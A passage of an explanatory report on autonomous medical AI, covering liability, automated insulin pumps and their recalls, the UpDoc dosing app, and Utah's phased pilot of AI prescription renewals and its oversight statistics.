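ChestLink's task is much broader than IDx-DR's. To call an X-ray normal, the software has to rule out a long list of diseases, often in someone who already has symptoms. Patients aren't routinely rescreened afterwards, so a missed tumour might go unnoticed until it causes trouble. Before ChestLink reports by itself, Oxipit analyses the hospital's past X-rays and reports to estimate how many normal ones it could clear. This is a sensible precaution, but if the old reports are the only standard, a tumour that the radiologists also missed will count as a correct "normal".

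ChestLink has had CE Class IIb certification in Europe for autonomous chest X-ray analysis since its launch in 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

Recent U.S. FDA decisions concern tools that assist a physician. In February 2026, the agency cleared software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, *Qure.ai's Chest X-Ray Reporting Tool Receives Additional FDA Clearances*, 2026). Two systems that draft whole reports for a radiologist to review have received breakthrough designation (Palmer, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, 2026). This designation can speed up the FDA's review, but it doesn't authorize a product for sale.

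### Who answers for a wrong result

When a doctor uses an advisory system, courts usually ask whether her care met the accepted standard. If she followed wrong advice, they ask whether a competent doctor would have noticed the problem, and if she overrode correct advice, whether she had a good reason. The software's output is evidence in both cases, but the doctor still makes the decision. A log showing that she dismissed a correct warning could look especially bad, which gives cautious doctors a reason to follow advice they doubt.

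In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (2025), Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto argue that a doctor's responsibility should reflect how much control she really had. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, has its doctors only check the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors start approving almost everything. If one of them is then blamed for an error, she becomes a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs partly to the developer and the hospital that designed the workflow.

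The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger when the diagnosis is autonomous. A family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't realistically catch a false negative. The developer chose the training data and the threshold, and having to pay for mistakes gives it a reason to reduce them. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, including by carrying medical liability insurance and through their agreements with users.

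IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls an "exceptional" arrangement. Such a contract divides liability between the developer and the clinic. It doesn't normally stop a patient from suing the clinic, and it gives the clinic little protection if the developer has neither the money nor the insurance to pay. A clinic also needs to know what the contract excludes, such as use on patients not covered by the device's label. A waiver of professional conduct rules, as in Utah's prescription pilot, protects against professional discipline rather than claims for compensation.

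The developer shouldn't answer for everything that goes wrong in screening. One reasonable principle, though not a statement of current law, is to start with whoever could most easily have prevented the error:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software missed disease visible in clear photographs | Developer |
| The quality check accepted unusable photographs | Developer |
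| A doctor screened a patient with blurred vision instead of referring her | Doctor |
| Nobody referred a patient after an "insufficient quality" output | Clinic |
| A patient with a positive result never got an appointment | Clinic |

The FDA authorized the screening software knowing that it missed about one case in eight. If the software performs as its label describes, a patient whose disease it missed may struggle to prove that the product was defective or that anyone was careless. A developer's promise to accept liability helps her only if it covers errors the developer expected as well as those caused by a fault.

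## Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin pump delivers insulin under the patient's skin and recalculates the dose every five minutes, whereas eye-screening software gives a patient a result and leaves treatment to others. Most pump users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too much insulin can lower glucose until the person has a seizure or passes out. But too little for several hours can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so the pump can't be made safe just by having it give less.

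The FDA's definition of the controlling software, which Innolitics reproduces, covers devices that calculate drug doses and command a pump to deliver them. On Liu and Liu's scale, this is A3, bounded delegated action. The patient and her clinician choose the settings, but nobody approves the individual doses.

### One step of the loop

A sensor with a fine filament under the skin estimates glucose and sends the reading to the pump. The pump gives a slow trickle of background insulin, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses. Between the two sits an algorithm such as Control-IQ, which runs on pumps made by Tandem. ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators, compares five such systems and notes that Control-IQ forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. CUH's *Tandem T:Slim X2* (2025), a guide for patients at Cambridge University Hospitals, gives its thresholds in mmol/L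 (multiply by 18 for the mg/dL used in the United States):

| Forecast glucose | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Stops background insulin |
| 3.9 to 6.3 | Reduces background insulin |
| 6.3 to 8.9 | Keeps the programmed rate |
| 8.9 to 10 | Increases background insulin |
| Above 10 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

Suppose a woman's pump is programmed to deliver 1.0 unit of insulin an hour. At 3:00 a.m. the sensor reads 4.8 mmol/L, and her glucose has been falling by 0.2 every five minutes. A straight-line forecast, which is simpler than the real one, puts her at 3.6 by 3:30. That is below 3.9, so the pump stops. Over the next five minutes it withholds a twelfth of a unit, which would have lowered her glucose by 0.25 mmol/L. At 3:05 the sensor reads 4.7 and the fall has slowed to 0.1 every five minutes. The new forecast is 4.1, so the pump restarts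 at a reduced rate.

Correction doses are larger. If the glucose forecast is 12.1 mmol/L and the pump's target is 6.1, she needs 2 units to lower her glucose by 6.0. Half a unit from an earlier dose is still working, so she needs 1.5 more. Control-IQ gives 60% of that, or 0.9 units. Withholding the other 40% is sensible because the pump can add insulin an hour later but can't remove any.

### What the user still does

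Injected insulin acts too slowly for the loop to handle a meal once its effect shows in the glucose readings. On most systems, users therefore count the carbohydrate in each meal and enter it, ideally 10 to 15 minutes before eating. They also enter planned exercise an hour or two ahead and replace the tubing set every two or three days. If they are ill and their ketones (the acids that cause ketoacidosis) rise above 1.5 mmol/L, CUH tells them to turn the automation off, because it can't raise insulin fast enough. The pump can't enforce this limit because it doesn't measure ketones.

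Users of automated systems have to stop entering carbohydrate they haven't eaten to get extra insulin, as people with older pumps sometimes did. The algorithm is also responding to the high reading, so the false entry makes low glucose more likely. The iLet, the most automated of the five systems, starts from the user's weight alone, and the user enters only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. It accepts no manual doses. A user who thinks it is giving too little insulin can get more only by announcing a meal she isn't eating, and ADCES warns that this disrupts how the system adapts to her needs.

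### Time in range

The main measure in trials is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, describes the pivotal trial of Control-IQ, in which 168 people aged 14 or over used either the automated system or a sensor and pump without automation for six months. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with automation, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% without it. Time with low glucose also fell compared with the control group. Because both groups had a sensor and a pump, the difference is good evidence that the algorithm itself helped. The automation ran for a median of 90% of the time, according to *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, a page from Dexcom, the sensor's manufacturer.

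Results from later trials are consistent for time in range but less so for low glucose. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomized trials and finds that time in range rose by 11.75 percentage points, with similar gains by day and by night. Daytime low glucose fell by only about three minutes a day, which could be due to chance. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a much larger reduction in low glucose among people whose average glucose was already fairly well controlled. Those using automated delivery spent 4.8 percentage points less of their time below 3.9 mmol/L than those using injections, or about 70 minutes less a day. But not everyone in the injection group had a continuous sensor, so some of that benefit may come from the sensor's warnings.

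Many people with type 2 diabetes also need insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a 13-week trial with 319 of them, in which time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials and found a larger gain of 22 points over conventional delivery, though the trials had only 786 participants in total.

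Time in range is imperfect evidence because the sensor that guides the pump usually also measures the result. If the sensor is wrong, the algorithm can keep the readings in range while the patient's actual glucose is out of range. The improvement is real, however, because it also appears in HbA1c, a laboratory test that reflects average glucose over about three months and does not depend on the sensor. HbA1c fell by 0.6 points more with automation than without in the 319-person trial, and by 0.38 points more across the seven Control-IQ trials.

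### Why nobody approves each dose

An insulin-dosing algorithm that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for each patient. A clinic with 500 patients would have to approve 144,000 decisions a day, which would take 200 hours at five seconds each. The approvals would also come too late. Clinicians often took more than an hour to respond even to TREWS sepsis alerts, and by then a 30-minute glucose forecast would be out of date. Asking patients to approve the doses instead would mean waking them repeatedly through the night, when they are least able to manage their own glucose.

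An approver would also add very little, because she would see only the sensor reading that the algorithm had already used. A single wrong step of a twelfth of a unit hardly matters, but a long run of them is dangerous, so oversight has to cover what limits, detects and stops such a run.

The limits differ between systems. Omnipod 5 can raise background insulin to at most four times its usual rate. The twiist pump has a maximum programmed in advance, and Control-IQ limits both the size and the frequency of its corrections. Errors can still cause harm within these limits. If the woman above received insulin at four times her usual rate for an hour, she would get 3 extra units, enough to lower her glucose by 9 mmol/L. She therefore also needs the rule that stops insulin when her glucose is forecast to go low.

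Monitoring mostly happens after the doses are delivered, when the patient and her clinic review weeks of glucose data against targets. At CUH, the targets are at least 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 3.9 mmol/L and less than 1% below 2.8 mmol/L. A clinician who sees too many lows changes the settings, which alters thousands of future doses.

### When the readings stop

An algorithm without readings can't steer, so each system needs a fallback mode. The five in the ADCES comparison handle lost sensor data differently:

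| System | What happens without sensor data |
|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Returns to the programmed rates after 20 minutes |
| twiist | Returns to the programmed rates within 30 minutes, once data have been missing for more than 15 |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives a steady rate set by the algorithm |
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a steady rate set by the algorithm, then returns to manual settings if the user doesn't enter a blood glucose reading in time |
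| iLet | Asks for blood glucose readings and keeps dosing for up to 72 hours, then stops insulin |

The iLet has no manual settings to return to because users never program any. With fuller automation, they don't have to find the right rates themselves, but they also have no tested plan when the system fails. ADCES calls a backup plan vital for iLet users. The pump displays recent daily doses, which could help them work out injections.

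### Alarms for what the loop can't handle

Automated insulin pumps seem to come with more alarms than glucose sensors alone, even though a pump that corrects most problems itself should need to interrupt its user only for the rest, such as a blocked tube, a lost sensor or high glucose that isn't responding to insulin. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, Shaw et al., 2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Of those with automated pumps, 49% had alarms several times a day and 36% often or always ignored them. Of those with only a sensor, 32% had alarms that often and 20% often or always ignored them. Only 18% of the people invited responded, and people chose their own devices, so the survey can't show that automation caused the difference.

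Users who ignore a low-glucose alarm may have alert fatigue, but they may also be right. By the time Control-IQ warns that glucose will soon be low, it has already cut off insulin, and CUH advises users not to rush to eat. If they do need carbohydrate, 3 to 7 grams may be enough, rather than the traditional 15. Yet 34% of automated-pump users told Everett and colleagues that they often or always overcorrected lows. Someone who has had diabetes for 20 years has to unlearn the habit of eating whenever the alarm sounds, because now she often needs only to watch her glucose. A pump could help by alerting users only to lows it is unlikely to prevent, and by showing how much to eat.

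### Wrong readings and false blockages

A pump can easily detect when sensor data are missing, but false readings can look normal. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to discard certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that read too low. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The notice gives no separate figure for people with automated pumps. It describes people who trusted a low reading and so ate too much or skipped insulin.

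A pump that acted on the reading would make the same mistake. If the sensor reads 4 mmol/L too low, it shows 3.5 when the woman's glucose is really 7.5, so Control-IQ stops her background insulin and her glucose climbs. The pump returns to its programmed rate once the forecast reaches 6.3, when her glucose is really 10.3, and doesn't exceed that rate until the forecast passes 8.9, when it is really 12.9. The algorithm could keep her glucose between 10.3 and 12.9 for as long as she wears the sensor, while her report shows excellent time in range. No cap or fallback would intervene, because the pump would be following its rules. Only a fingerstick test or her symptoms could reveal the error, and moderately high glucose may cause no symptoms.

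Falsely high readings are more urgent, because the pump responds with extra insulin. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes an earlier Abbott recall for that error.

Software can also mishandle accurate readings. When a sensor reconnects after a gap, the pump has to estimate what happened in between. In February 2025, Tandem found that a new version of its software got this estimate wrong if glucose was above about 14 mmol/L at either end of the gap, and could then give too much or too little insulin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 63 affected units. Tandem phoned the users and told them to switch the automation off. Their pumps kept running on the programmed rates, so the fallback mode also let users shut down the algorithm without cutting off insulin.

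Six months later, a second defect could trigger an unexpected correction dose in pumps paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. RegDataLab, which copies FDA records, lists 122,958 units in the recall. The FDA gave this recall a less serious class, but its size shows that an error in an automated prescriber can endanger more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because the same code runs in every pump with that software version.

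The largest number of reported injuries comes from a safety feature meant to stop the pump and alert the user when insulin can't get through the tubing. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that didn't exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. We can't calculate an injury rate without knowing how many people used the pumps and for how long.

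The design relies on a person who may be asleep when the alarm sounds. If the woman sleeps through a false blockage alarm at 1 a.m. and wakes at 7, she misses 6 units of background insulin, and pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in reserve. Alert fatigue from earlier false alarms adds to the risk. Automatic retries would help after a false alarm, but if the blockage is real, insulin can build up in the tube and arrive all at once. A second alarm on a partner's phone might be safer.

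The alarm can also fail. The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) describes Dexcom receivers whose speakers might stay silent when glucose is dangerously high or low. It also describes Tandem pumps in which a speaker fault could stop insulin delivery, with 700 reported adverse events and 59 injuries.

A dosing limit can sometimes reveal a pump fault. In March 2026, Insulet recalled about 1.2 million Omnipod 5 pods because some had a torn tube that leaked insulin inside the device. The pump could not sense the leak directly, but if glucose stayed high, the algorithm kept adding insulin until it reached its maximum, which set off an alert. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) cautions that not every faulty pod would trigger this alert. A second recall that year involved leaks just above the skin, and Insulet had reported 24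 serious injuries by 20 May, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*.

Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports that the FDA warned of wrong dose calculations, lost communication and cyberattacks when it authorized Control-IQ in 2019. In these recalls, most of the reported injuries came from faulty sensors and false blockage alarms, which testing the algorithm alone would have missed.

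### UpDoc

UpDoc is an app that adjusts long-acting insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Many of these patients inject this insulin once a day, and finding the right dose takes weeks of small changes. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025 (K253281). Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that the company describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. The company is also building one of the heart failure agents for ADVOCATE.

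FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc works. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports her readings and symptoms by voice or text, or has a glucose meter send the readings directly. One part of the software talks with the patient, and another applies the clinician's rule to work out the instruction. No clinician approves the individual changes, so UpDoc is also past the delegation boundary, although the patient still injects the insulin herself.

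When a rule sets the dose instead of the language model, the model can't invent a dose, and patients can't prompt it to give one. The same readings always produce the same instruction, so the company can test the rule at every limit, and a clinician who questions a dose can recalculate it by hand. The company can also replace the language model without changing how the app doses. This separation matters because a wrong dose of insulin is dangerous even as advice. The FDA's proposed framework for generative AI ranks guidance on adjusting basal insulin as high risk, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

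As with the company's ADVOCATE agent, the rule depends on the accuracy of the information the conversation collects. Suppose the rule adds 2 units if three morning readings average more than 130 mg/dL. A patient's readings are 128, 126 and 115, an average of 123, so her dose should stay the same. If the model mistakes "one fifteen" for "one fifty", the average becomes 135 and the app tells her to take 2 more units, even though it applied the rule correctly. Reading the number back to her would catch most such mistakes, and a connected meter would avoid them. The maximum dose limits the harm from any that remain.

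The closest thing to a clinical trial of UpDoc tested an earlier system. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* traces UpDoc to a randomized trial that its founders led at Stanford before starting the company. The trial, published in December 2023, tested a voice-based AI system for adjusting basal insulin. It can't show how well UpDoc's own language model conducts the conversation.

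The FDA relied on software documentation, tests of whether people could use the UpDoc app safely, and its similarity to d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system. It did not rely on a clinical study of UpDoc itself, and its summary marks the heading for clinical studies "not applicable". This evidence is reasonable for the dose calculation, since testing can check a fixed rule thoroughly. It is weaker support for the app's conversation with patients, who can mumble, forget an episode of low blood sugar, or describe it in words the software doesn't recognize.

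The clearance also includes a plan for changes that UpDoc may make later without a new application. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, but the company may adjust the default glucose target, redefine which symptoms count as low glucose, and raise the highest dose that a clinician can enter. That limit exists partly to catch typing errors, such as 400 instead of 40. Raising it would presumably not change the maximum a clinician has set for an individual patient.

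## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

UpDoc applies a dosing rule that the patient's own clinician has set. Doctronic, a health-technology company in New York, has built an AI system that decides whether patients can keep taking drugs that someone else prescribed. Utah is phasing in the system's authority to renew prescriptions. At first, a physician approves every renewal. Later, the system would renew prescriptions by itself, and physicians would check its decisions afterwards.

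The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, where a state temporarily suspends particular rules for one company in return for safeguards and data. Utah's legislature created its sandbox in 2024, and Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026.

### From request to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the steps:

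1. The patient creates an account, reads a notice that she is dealing with AI, and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, it tells her it is unable to help.
3. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician takes over.
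4. The AI asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had.
5. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system prepares a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply for the pharmacy she chooses. If the case is complex, the information conflicts or something suggests a safety problem, it escalates the case to a physician.

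The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can escalate it to a Doctronic physician. Once physicians no longer check renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional who can stop one before the patient gets the drug.

The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The signed list has 192 drugs, and the state has since removed two, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician. Doctronic does not tell the patient's own doctor about a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although the renewal appears in the Surescripts data.

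About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users much less likely.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Cases under the signed agreement | What physicians review |
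|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase one is level A2 (human-confirmed execution), and phase two crosses the delegation boundary. Under Utah's draft law, neither phase two's look-back nor phase three's spot checks would count as meaningful review.

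Sources disagree about what the 250 refers to. The signed agreement set the original threshold at 250 patients across all drugs, but Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the number meant the first 250 in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state has changed the rule. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves.

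The change could make phase one much longer. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will have to check 2,250 prescriptions before all nine have left phase one.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% for reasons such as the patient needing new lab tests.

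The state's data sheet gives two figures for how often physicians accepted the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The first physician to review a case found the renewal appropriate 91% of the time. In the other 9%, she wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The second physician disagreed with her in most of these cases, so at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

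Combining these figures gives the outcome of a typical 100 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician approved | 2 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

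The 97% figure is biased upward because only the doubtful cases got a second review, which could raise the figure but never lower it. If the second physicians had also reviewed the 91 of every 100 renewals that the first approved, and had questioned one in twenty of them, only about 86 of the 100 would have had both physicians' approval.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the company needs good results to advance. The state has started an independent review but has not yet published its findings. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, so it is unclear how precise the percentages are. With 200 recommended renewals, for example, a 91% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

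The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask a patient on a blood thinner about bleeding, the physician might see nothing wrong. The same weakness made ratings of clinicians' notes unreliable in the Nigerian study.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Establishing that would require two physicians to judge the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers. In the published figures, the second physicians saw only cases that the first physician had questioned, and they usually disagreed with her.

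The status page published three months into the pilot reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. These findings are reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but they can't show how safe the AI would be alone, because physicians could stop a bad renewal before it reached a patient.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were overcautious. That would save some patients a wait, but the AI would be approving cases it would previously have sent to a physician, and a good record at the stricter setting is little evidence of how well it would handle them.

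### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose physicians find no serious error in n renewals. If the system makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Renewals with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors still possible per 100,000 renewals |
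|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below these bounds, but 250 cases are too few to show this. If the system made a serious error in one renewal per 1,000, phase one would have a 78% chance of finding none, and phases one and two together would have a 29% chance.

These figures also assume that physicians recognize every serious error. If they catch only 60%, finding no serious errors in 250 cases rules out error rates above 2%, rather than above 1.2%. Some harms, such as bleeding or a drop in potassium, may appear weeks later, so a physician who reads the case on the day of the renewal can't see them.

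The evidence is much weaker for individual drugs. Under the signed agreement, the first 1,250 patients would average six or seven for each of the 192 drugs. Seven cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 35%. Most renewals would probably be for common drugs such as statins, and some drugs might not come up at all. Even an error-free record with statins would be almost no evidence that the system handles a blood thinner safely.

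Counting by group is therefore an improvement. The class of drugs that reduce clotting consists of apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor and aspirin. If physicians check 250 renewals in this class and the drugs are equally common, that gives 50 per drug, enough to rule out error rates above about 6%. That is still a weak guarantee for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence slightly. Doctronic says many people come straight back to renew a second or third drug, so several of the 250 renewals may come from one patient.

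In phase three, the number of cases would grow quickly, but physicians would check few of them. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes 10 serious errors. A 10% random sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample would miss them all about 60% of the time. The state could reduce this risk by having physicians continue to review every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and only a sample of the rest.

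The signed agreement uses how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark for leaving phase one but sets no minimum rate, while Utah's later agreements do. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and its physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Rates of 91% and 97% would both miss the first target.

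A pass mark for agreement is useful but doesn't measure safety directly, as the American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a June letter to the licensing board. The agreement rate gives a request for a blood test the same weight as a renewal that could kill someone. The rate can also rise because of automation bias, which a test with planted errors would reveal.

### The case for automating renewals

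Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as repetitive work that takes up physicians' time and leaves patients waiting. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets on a Friday could get more within minutes instead of waiting for a clinic to reopen.

Supporters also cite an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed leads to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure includes people who forget, can't afford or don't want their drugs, and faster renewals help few of them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting a prescription, but he counts cost among them. The Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026)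 to track adherence, access and costs. Three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

The most persuasive argument for the pilot is that physicians often give ordinary renewals little attention. A covering physician may approve a long queue of requests without speaking to any of the patients, whereas the AI asks every patient about side effects and other medicines. But national data on how carefully physicians review renewals are limited, so nobody knows how much better or worse the AI is than the usual process. The pilot could help measure the difference by having some physicians handle the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendation.

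Doctronic's earlier evidence doesn't fill this gap. The company compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits and found that treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Company researchers took part in that study, and treating urgent-care patients differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. They warned that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

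The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. It added that the board should have made its recommendation through a public meeting.

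The state's reply is a good argument against stopping phase one, in which a physician still makes the final decision. It is much weaker for phases two and three, where the board's objection matters most. For those phases, the state pointed to escalation rules and random sampling, but a patient whose renewal was wrong would already have the tablets by the time sampling caught the error.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the suspension in May. It worried that physicians under pressure to work quickly would rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, and it asked for records of how often physicians reject them. The published agreement rates provide some of this information, showing that physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals.

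The two sides now meet in a joint working group. New proposals go to that group before approval, which addresses the board's complaint about process but not its medical objection.

### Should the AI need full health records?

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, diagnoses or doctors' notes. Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes and her kidneys are slowly failing. She feels well, answers every question honestly and collects her tablets on time, so nothing prompts the AI to escalate. A blood test in her clinic's records would show the problem.

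The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three options:

- Doctronic must obtain the patient's records, or she must have a free video visit with one of its clinicians.
- Doctronic must recommend one of these, but the patient can decline both and give a reason.
- Nothing changes.

The office recommends the second option. It argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. It also notes that other people renew prescriptions with limited information, such as Utah pharmacists, who can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The office warns that a strict requirement might shut out the people who need the service most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

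The first argument doesn't fit the drug list. The list includes metformin, for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid tests. The memorandum also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for some of the drugs it leaves on the list.

The comparison with pharmacists is also limited, as the office partly acknowledges. An emergency refill is a stopgap, and the pharmacist may know the patient. Doctronic's service is for chronic disease, and the office concedes in its memorandum that a long record is most informative for such conditions.

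The argument about access is better but overstated. Under the strict option, someone without a doctor could still use the service by accepting the free video visit. That option would shut out only people who can't or won't take part in a visit. A visit wouldn't recover old test results, but the clinician could order new ones.

The office also proposes extra safeguards for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, planned procedures and other risks, and refer any "yes" to a physician. Patients on these drugs would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about 90 days. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, which can disturb the body's salt levels, Doctronic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. These rules address harms that 250 clean cases can't rule out, and would work even if the error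 rate stayed unknown.

### The waiver of conduct rules

Utah law lets only licensed professionals authorize prescriptions. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against Doctronic for letting its AI do so, as long as the company follows the agreement's terms. The division also won't enforce certain unprofessional-conduct rules against a Doctronic physician who relies on the AI and whose only role is to be named as the prescriber.

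This second waiver matters most after phase one. A Doctronic physician will still be the listed prescriber when the AI decides independently, according to Drug Topics (2026). Her name would be on prescriptions she had never seen. The state tells patients on its FAQ page that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards have not changed, but the division has promised not to enforce some of them in this situation.

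Patients can still sue, but the state found that Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Companies in the program must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

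### The FDA question

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. States license medical professionals, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under Utah's authority. Some experts believe it falls under the FDA's because it directly affects treatment. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

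The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue, but it doesn't settle whether the software is a medical device, and the agency could change its position. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. UpDoc went through FDA review for software that applies a clinician's dosing rule, so software that decides whether treatment should continue seems to need at least as much scrutiny. Doctronic's best counterargument is that its AI can't change a dose.

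### The pilot's current phase and its successors

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, and no public report shows it in a later phase. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026. The state can extend the term, but the FAQ page has no notice of an extension or of phase two starting for any group of drugs.

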